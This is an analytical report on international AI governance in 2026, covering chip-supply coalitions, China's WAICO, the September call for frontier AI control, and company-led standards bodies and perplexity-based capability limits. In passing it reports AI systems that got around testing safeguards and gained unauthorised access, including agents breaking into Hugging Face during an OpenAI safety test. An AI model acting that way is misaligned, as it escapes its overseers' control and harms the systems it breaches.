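Having to choose between the two groups would also hurt some partners much more than others. The United Kingdom would give up little by staying out of a Chinese organisation, but a mineral exporter that sells to both sides would lose something either way and may reasonably ask what it would get in exchange. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan, the coalition would lose access to the minerals it recruited Kazakhstan to provide.

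China's Foreign Ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by complaining in general terms about closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI, 凤凰网 reports. Sending the letter unchanged would make that criticism much more persuasive to undecided governments, because members of Pax Silica are currently free to join any other initiative they like.

### Could Pax Silica enforce a standard?

Some commentators have called Pax Silica a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment reports this view but notes that the State Department has always presented the initiative as more about AI than semiconductors. The members do control such chokepoints, but the tests of a credible coalition also include whether they would use them.

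The 24 signatories have a strong position in chip supply. They include the home countries of ASML and the three leading memory makers, so they could stop most production of advanced chips at either the lithography or the memory stage. But they cannot yet supply a complete chip without Taiwan. TSMC's new plants abroad are all in member countries, but they will reduce this dependence only slightly.

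The members make chips that outsiders can't easily replace, at least for large training runs, but they also have few substitutes for Chinese minerals. The Atlantic Council argues that Australia and India cannot meet the group's needs alone, and it recommends a fund to build refineries in countries that mine the ores. Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan have since joined, adding to the coalition's supply of ore. But China's leverage comes mainly from refining, so the coalition would still have to expect retaliation if it tried to withhold chips from China.

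The members' interests diverge most over AI rules. The EU has detailed legal requirements for AI developers, while the American government has collected 35 signatures for a statement against strict regulation. The Gulf states mainly want chips, and South Korea wants to sell memory to as many customers as possible. All can support diversified supply chains because these give sellers more customers and buyers more suppliers. A standard that required sellers to turn customers away would quickly divide the members.

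The coalition has no standard, so its members have no breaches to detect. The Panama platform is the only monitoring project that may have a budget. Kazakhstan's second membership was easy to see only because both organisations announced it. Secret resale of chips, or a training run that breaks a testing rule, would be much harder to find.

The coalition's weakest point is its members' willingness to refuse sales. No member has promised the others that it will do so. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines came from earlier talks among three governments, and the United States acts under its own law when it denies a licence. Pax Silica pushes its members towards coordinated export controls, as Stanciuc notes, but each government still decides for itself. The Atlantic Council says members need to see value in the initiative beyond the next three years, which is roughly when the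 Trump administration ends. A government that doubts that Pax Silica will last longer than that has little reason to make its companies give up sales for it.

Supporters can fairly reply that the initiative is only a year old and that enforcement was never its main purpose. The Atlantic Council sees it as an attempt to build an economic order, whereas earlier policies mostly denied technology to China. It suggests that the group could become "a de facto global AI regulatory zone", in which a product approved for one member's market would be ready for the others. The members have not started to write the rules this would require, and the EU is very unlikely to replace the AI Act with them.

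A security standard for large data centres is probably the most realistic place to begin. The United States already sets security terms for buyers such as G42 and Humain, but only one deal at a time. If the San Francisco working group on security wrote a common version, a company in India or Qatar could know in advance what it had to do to get chips, and an auditor in Japan could check that it had done so. Members that buy chips would gain predictability, and those that sell them would lose few customers. But the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to bargain and accept that a buyer who met the published standard had earned its licence.

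## China's organisation, the middle powers and talks between Washington and Beijing

China proposed its own international AI organisation five months before the United States launched Pax Silica. Premier Li Qiang suggested it in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions, according to Tanner and colleagues. The organisation now has more members than Pax Silica but far fewer of the suppliers that matter for advanced chips. A third set of governments, which includes neither the United States nor China, began pressing for international oversight of frontier models in September 2026.

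### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 and that no country had formally announced its membership before then. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Two weeks later, Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

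The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica, whose declaration is only a political statement. WAICO's agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Such bodies usually have their own staff, budget and voting rules, and governments usually have to ratify the treaty after signing it. China was the first member to ratify, in early November. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote a Foreign Ministry spokesman who said China was still working to get the organisation running and that it would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

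China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the United Nations system. Chinese officials present it differently, and the agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

The agreement's stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, which are too general to check whether anyone is meeting them. Other Chinese bodies have more specific plans. At the July conference, China's economic planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. A week earlier in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate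 models.

That invitation is formally separate from WAICO, but it would make an obvious first project for the organisation. Many members have no safety institute and would find it expensive to develop their own tests. If China gave them a ready-made set of benchmarks and trained their officials to use it, they would have little reason to pay for another. A bloc that moves first in this way can win a coordination game without any control over chips.

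### What China can offer

Members might want models, computing power or training from China. These differ a good deal in how much influence they give it.

China's open-weight models are probably the most useful of the three. But governments that never join WAICO can download them too, so China can't offer them as a reward for membership or withdraw them from a member that ignores a standard.

China could withhold computing power from other countries, but it has little to spare. A few thousand chips would still matter a lot to a small country that wants a national data centre, though they would not be enough to train a frontier model.

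Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Even if all of them went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. That could be enough to staff a small testing office, and people trained in particular methods tend to keep using those methods.

The organisation's members are much weaker in production than Pax Silica's. Together they have at most 25% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, by the UN panel's figures, and probably not much more than China's own 15%, since the other 10% also includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf. None of the members named so far makes the most advanced lithography machines or the latest high-bandwidth memory. Their one strong chokepoint is China's refining of rare earths, which China has already used on its own to get American rules suspended.

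### The September call

On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a one-page statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it makes three requests:

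- Companies should develop safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

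The first request is oddly worded, because companies can't make testing mandatory for their competitors. A government would have to do that. The signatories did not promise to pass such laws, but each could require tests for models sold in its own market without waiting for a UN institution.

The launch signatories were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, 21 countries had signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not.

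Eight of the 20 had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative that favours light regulation, when they asked for mandatory testing. Kazakhstan has signed with all three groups, a practice the State Department objects to in its leaked letter on choosing sides.

| Group | Signatories | What they control | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 | Chip design, lithography, high-bandwidth memory | Taiwan's factories, most rare-earth refining |
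| WAICO | 38 | Rare-earth refining, leading open-weight models | Advanced lithography, leading-edge manufacturing, the latest memory |
| September call | 20 countries and the Commission at launch | Lithography, minerals, Gulf energy and capital, access to the EU market | Most chip design, manufacturing, memory and frontier developers |

ASML is based in the Netherlands, which signed, and is the only company in the third group's countries that is the sole supplier of a finished product in the chip industry. Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in ASML's most advanced machines, is based in Germany, another member. The group does not include Taiwan or South Korea, and it has few developers of frontier models to whom the requested tests would apply.

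### Could the smaller suppliers bargain as a bloc?

Diplomats use "middle powers" to mean states that have real economic weight but cannot set the rules alone. At an event summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe asked how such states can influence AI safety when frontier AI is developed elsewhere. One answer is that some of them control things frontier developers need. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together stop the production of advanced chips, and might ask for a say in AI standards in return for supplying them.

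Surprisingly, the Shapley value used earlier implies that these three can get less by bargaining together than separately. Suppose a chip needs American design, Dutch lithography, Taiwanese manufacturing and Korean memory, with a single indispensable supplier of each. All four have the same power to stop production, so each gets a quarter of the value, and the three smaller suppliers get three quarters between them. If these three bargain as one, their share falls to half, because they now have one veto instead of three and the American supplier still has its own.

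Rival memory makers gained by uniting because customers could otherwise play them off against each other, which customers can't do with suppliers of different things.

That calculation assumes that each supplier is free to refuse. If Washington can overrule any one of them acting alone, but not all three at once, the case for a bloc looks much better:

| Share of the three smaller suppliers | Each can refuse alone | Washington can overrule any one alone |
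|---|---|---|
| Bargaining separately | 75% | 0% |
| Bargaining as a bloc | 50% | 50% |

Both columns are partly right. American export law limits what Taiwan and the Netherlands can decide alone, but the Dutch held out for six months before joining Pax Silica. A bloc would mainly protect its members from pressure. It would also give customers one set of conditions instead of three that might conflict.

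There are serious practical objections. Withholding lithography machines would take effect slowly, since TSMC could keep using the ones it has for as long as it could service them. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence and would be very unlikely to stop chip production over a testing standard. Every member of the bloc would also need the finished chips, most of which American companies design. The order against Anthropic showed that Washington can also cut off foreigners' access to models overnight. The Emirates, which signed the September call, had just gained easier access to American technology in July and would have a lot to lose.

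I expect middle powers to use access to their markets as leverage before they use their factories. The EU can require test results from any developer that wants European customers. Canada, Australia and Singapore could accept the same results, which would make the combined market harder for developers to give up. Middle powers would then hold their chokepoints in the chip supply chain in reserve, to gain a say when the United States writes conditions for chip buyers.

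### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed on one limit on AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting. The agreement didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted or provide a way to verify the other's compliance. Their truce of October 2025 was more concrete, but it covered rare earths and export blacklists, not AI testing.

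The talks and leaders' meetings of September and November 2026 do not appear to have closed that gap. Neither Washington nor Beijing signed the AI safety declaration from a Paris meeting on 9 November. At the end of that month, the British prime minister was still asking nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, which suggests that the two largest AI powers had not agreed even on that principle in a form other countries could join.

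### Does a safety standard need both?

The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power that has gone into frontier models. A safety standard for these models that neither country accepts therefore applies to hardly any of them. If only one accepts it, that country's developers bear the burden of complying while the other's catch up. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) raised this doubt about the September call the day after its launch.

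Staff and executives at AI companies, including Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in a July 2026 statement. They wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they wanted the ability to slow development but did not yet ask anyone to do so.

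One reply is that outsiders can change what the two countries stand to gain. In the earlier game over a dangerous capability, each state gained 1 more by going ahead than by holding back, whatever the other did. If other countries impose a penalty of more than 1 on any state that goes ahead, for example by closing their markets to its AI products, each state does better by holding back.

The smaller group would have to detect the breach and punish both countries equally, including the one that defends many of its members. It would also have to punish developers that sell only at home, who would not be hurt by the closing of a foreign market. I doubt the group could do this for a capability with major military value. It might manage it for a commercial product, since companies would lose more from missed sales.

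The other reply is that useful work can start before the two powers agree. The best evidence is the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it alongside nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The signatories include some of the American developers that a standard would have to cover, although the American government did not sign.

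The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and benchmarks. Developers also committed to being able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This can't cover open-weight models that others have already downloaded. They made a weaker promise on outside evaluation, which they will support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

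The declaration has no deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That is a fair criticism of the promises about shutdown and risk management, which nobody outside a company can easily check. It matters less for the common format, because people will notice if a developer doesn't publish its results, and a format becomes more useful as more people adopt it. But Google, Meta and every Chinese developer are missing from the list, so the comparison of results will have large gaps.

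Both sides of this argument are right about different standards. A smaller group can start on measurement and reporting, and governments that join later can adopt methods that others have tried. A limit on what developers may build needs both the United States and China, at least if one developer not bound by it could do catastrophic harm.

### Forums that include both

All 193 UN member states could take part in the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the consultations beforehand, while most other groups put safety first. That helps to explain why WAICO, which promises training, attracted so many members so quickly. The dialogue can help countries without chips or frontier developers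 to join the discussion, but it can't deny anyone chips or market access. The United States sent a working-level official, and the current mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

Britain will try a smaller forum, the G20. It holds the group's presidency in 2027 and wants members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and he will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

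The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU, so it brings together most of the countries with leverage over AI. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands takes part mainly through the EU. The group works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing can block a text or weaken it until both can sign. Disclosure and independent checks seem the most promising subjects, because the Paris signatories have already agreed to work on them and the UK AI Security Institute has experience testing frontier models. The G20 has no inspectors, so members would have to do the checking themselves or accept one another's results.

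Burnham's plan has also become part of a domestic argument about whether Britain should legislate first. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, and the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report *Guardrails for growth* in November. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That order would let Britain write a law that fits whatever the G20 agrees, but it also means British negotiators will ask other countries to accept independent checks that no British AI statute yet requires.

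## Standards set by the AI companies

Companies often set technical standards without waiting for a government. One company's product can become a de facto standard when so many people build on it that everyone else has to work with it, or several companies can agree on a common text. The leading American AI developers have set software standards the first way. In 2026 they tried the second way for testing frontier models, and then for limiting how capable those models become.

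### Standards that spread through use

Programmers use CUDA, a software platform Nvidia released in 2007, to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. AI researchers wrote so many of their tools for it that a company switching to other chips has to rewrite or retest much of its code. No committee approved CUDA, and Nvidia alone decides how it changes. CUDA covers how people program chips but not how they test models. A company with enough engineers can also do without it, as Google does on its TPUs.

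The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, also spread through use, but Anthropic, which invented it, later gave up control. Anthropic published it as an open specification in late 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. In December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* lists Google, Microsoft, Bloomberg and Cloudflare among the first members. Rivals had less reason to write a competing protocol once Anthropic could no longer change the existing one to suit itself.

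Safety standards rarely spread this way, because a developer that ignores one doesn't lose any connections. Companies that want a shared safety standard usually have to negotiate one.

The AI companies' early attempts at standards produced little that anyone had to follow. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote safety research, standards and best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). In September 2024, the Geneva-based World Digital Technology Academy published security requirements for the supply chain of large language models, which covers the data, software and other components that go into them. Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent from China contributed, as did Google, Meta and Microsoft from the United States. There is little public evidence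 that anyone has adopted the standard, no government is known to require it, and the American developers don't seem to have built on it in their later plans. Companies from rival countries can agree fairly easily on a text that doesn't require any of them to change anything.

### From the G7 to a body modelled on FINRA

The heads of the largest AI companies took their proposals to the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, days after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Axios' *New global order* reports what they told the leaders behind closed doors. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, asked for an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter" as advanced AI spread. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to AI labs like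 his, and wanted an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards and analyse risks.

"Globally accepted" could include China, but all three executives also urged Western powers to work together so that democracies would stay ahead in AI. Beijing seems unlikely to accept standards from a group with that aim.

In July, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described the standards body in more detail. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers at the industry's expense, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI version would work as follows:

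- The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Less capable models would be exempt.
- Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them with federal agencies and the national laboratories for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.
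- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would apply to open and closed models from any country.
- The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass.
- If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

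Most of the money would come from industry, since the body would need to hire excellent researchers and buy a lot of compute. Hassabis hoped other countries would later build on this American start to create shared international standards. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he added that independent experts should hold most of the board seats and that the body should ideally be running by the end of the year. Amodei preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. All three company heads wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, but they disagreed about how much power the US government should have.

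If the body in Hassabis's plan raises its thresholds as the best models improve, a model that needed testing in spring might be exempt by autumn, although it would be just as dangerous. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so many of them could escape testing this way. A fixed threshold for each dangerous skill would avoid the problem, but the body would then have more models to test every year.

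### OpenAI's paper and the Standards Authority

By September, pressure for common rules had grown. Two researchers had resigned from leading AI companies and issued public warnings, and OpenAI had disclosed that during a safety test its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

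Six days later, OpenAI published a separate proposal for international standards, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, summarises. The United States would lead, working through CAISI and national industry bodies. The standards would build on the network of safety institutes, which OpenAI lists in ten other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Kenya. They would cover three subjects:

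- how much AI research inside a company AI systems carry out themselves, and how fast this is moving towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors
- which automated research processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how companies classify, track and report incidents, with a common scale of severity

OpenAI stressed that these would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to write them into law. OpenAI's plan is easier for other countries to accept than Hassabis's, because they could help write the standards from the beginning and wouldn't have to treat an American body's verdict as final. It is also less demanding for OpenAI, since Hassabis's plan would eventually have barred models that failed from the American market.

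On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch their AI safety group by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

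*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of the same report, gives a fuller account. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules, and the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first. The Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it should also run tests itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to run enough tests.

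The working group had discussed candidates for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, but had not yet approached every candidate. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

| | Hassabis's plan | OpenAI's paper | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly industry | Probably governments and industry, through existing bodies | Presumably its founders |
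| Powers | Voluntary review, later a condition of deployment in the United States | None unless governments adopt the standards | Not set out |
| Scope | Frontier models from any country, open or closed | Frontier models and automated AI research | Frontier models, at first without Meta and many open-model developers |
| Other countries | Expected to build on the American start | Safety institutes in ten countries | No formal role reported |
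| Early December 2026 | No federal body created | Still a proposal | Not known to have launched |

The Standards Authority would resemble FINRA much less than its founders suggest. American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or put them out of business by expelling them. A developer that left the Standards Authority would lose only a badge. Losing it might matter if insurers, cloud providers or government buyers began to ask for the badge, but none is known to have promised to do so.

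In a September policy statement, OpenAI said it would build a voluntary effort "with or without government support" and asked for compatible standards abroad. It also supports the Appia Foundation, which works to make safety practices usable across companies and countries. A voluntary body can do some useful work before any law exists, especially on incident reports and auditors' qualifications, where companies can learn from one another without giving up a product.

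### A limit based on predicting text

In November, the companies moved from testing models to discussing how capable models should be allowed to become. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Testers record the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, they calculate

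loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), and perplexity = *e*^loss.

Suppose a model gives the next four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely options. Better models score lower on both measures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, its models' perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

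Developers would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the broader argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each step up. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to The Rupture Brief, the post names no outside verifier.

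Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But he found three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

One is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Some of Kaplan's figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores from an index that Anthropic uses to track overall capability:

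| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objected that developers can change the number by altering how they train a model or format the test. Under a limit, a company would want its base model to look worse than it is. The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

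Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would achieve. Among open-weight models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year's normal progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to closed models, and developers facing a real cap would put much more effort into whatever it left uncovered. Still, doubling the time available for safety work would be valuable, so Kaplan's figures are a stronger argument against relying on perplexity alone than against using it at all.

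Verification seems the more serious problem. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their heights. A safety institute could fix this by keeping a secret collection of text and scoring every base model on it. It would have to calculate loss per character, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Companies would also have to give it access to unreleased models.

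Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Those evaluators could also check a loss figure.

Both companies have also slowed down on their own, at least briefly. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). These delays require some sacrifice, so they are better evidence of good faith than another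 statement of principles, but they are short enough that neither company risked falling far behind.

### Who gains from common rules

The large developers have business reasons to want a common standard. One set of tests costs less than a different set for every government, and a predictable review is much better for them than a sudden order to withdraw a product. A disaster caused by one developer's model would also hurt its rivals, because governments would probably restrict them all.

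Smaller rivals may view these standards differently. If testing a model costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $200 million spends 10%. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in the Straits Times.

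Hassabis answers that startups and universities would be exempt unless they built a frontier model, and that the board would include open-source representatives. OpenAI says its standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, and that both open and closed developers should have a say. The exemption would spare most small companies the cost of testing, but not a challenger that has just built a frontier model and has to pay for tests before it has earned much. If the Standards Authority goes ahead as reported, the companies that fund it will have a lot of influence over which models count as frontier. A regulator that depends on the firms it regulates may come to serve them, a problem known as regulatory capture. An independent majority on the board and some public funding would help prevent this.

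Antitrust law raises a related difficulty. American courts usually weigh an industry standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they are much harsher on rivals who simply agree to produce less. A shared testing method is unlikely to be a problem, but an agreement among leading developers to stop training at a certain loss resembles a limit on output, even if they make it for safety reasons.

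Companies can also break the law by abusing a standards process. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law could apply to that conduct. If a committee of closed-model developers wrote rules that no open-weight model could meet, it might face a similar suit.

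FINRA has some protection from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it and approves most of its rules. Without government oversight, the Standards Authority would have neither that protection nor compulsory membership, so it would have a practical need for the antitrust waiver Amodei requested. Companies may face less legal risk if each adopts the limits individually, as Pachocki suggests, than if they sign a joint contract, but rivals that publicly invite each other to slow down still take some legal risk.

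None of these arrangements include Chinese developers. If a cap held the American leaders to 52% of their normal speed while Chinese open-weight developers continued at full speed, a three-month American lead would disappear in about six months. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would slow down too. Hassabis would cover Chinese models through the American market. This could work for companies that host a Chinese model for American customers, but it would not stop someone from downloading the weights and running them privately.

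Nvidia is also missing from the Standards Authority. As a member, it could have made following a standard a condition of buying its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific. Nvidia also profits when developers train more models, so any effective limit on training would reduce its sales. One founder of the Authority, Google, has some control over chip supply through its TPUs, but a developer that Google turned away could go to Nvidia.

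Nvidia took part in drawing up the Dumfries House Principles, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. King Charles had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the ten principles on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). They call for caution at the frontier, human accountability where the stakes are highest, AI that is safe and honest by design, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Faisal (2026) points out in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that they have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement.

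Nvidia could support these principles and oppose a standards body without contradicting itself, because the principles don't specify what a company should measure or when it should stop. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said engineers still had to put them into practice, starting with who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life.

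## How partner countries take part in writing standards

Denmark makes no advanced chips and has no frontier developer, yet Danish Standards runs the secretariat of JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. Countries in a similar position can propose a standard, send experts to draft it, or vote against a text. The main international committee's rules allow them a fairly large role if they can spare the people.

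### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC set up that committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), in 2017, and its work includes basic terms, data, trustworthiness and applications, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Its members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote, regardless of size. Participating members must vote on the committee's drafts, while observers receive the documents and can comment.

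Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a standard usually goes through these stages:

1. **Proposal.** A national body or another eligible organisation suggests a standard. Two-thirds of the participating members voting must agree, and at least five of them must offer experts.
2. **Preparation.** A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. **Committee.** Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and the committee has to respond to every comment.
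4. **Enquiry.** National bodies vote on the draft for 12 weeks.
5. **Approval.** If the draft then changes on technical points, members usually vote once more, yes or no.
6. **Publication.**

A country without frontier developers could use the first stage to propose, for example, a method for testing models in languages that large developers neglect. It would need four other countries to supply experts, and it could nominate the project leader.

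The second stage probably gives a small country more influence than any vote. Experts in a working group act in a personal capacity and decide by consensus, so one well-prepared expert can change a clause that a whole delegation could not change later. The committee's leaders must try to resolve sustained opposition, but if they fail, they can go ahead without unanimity.

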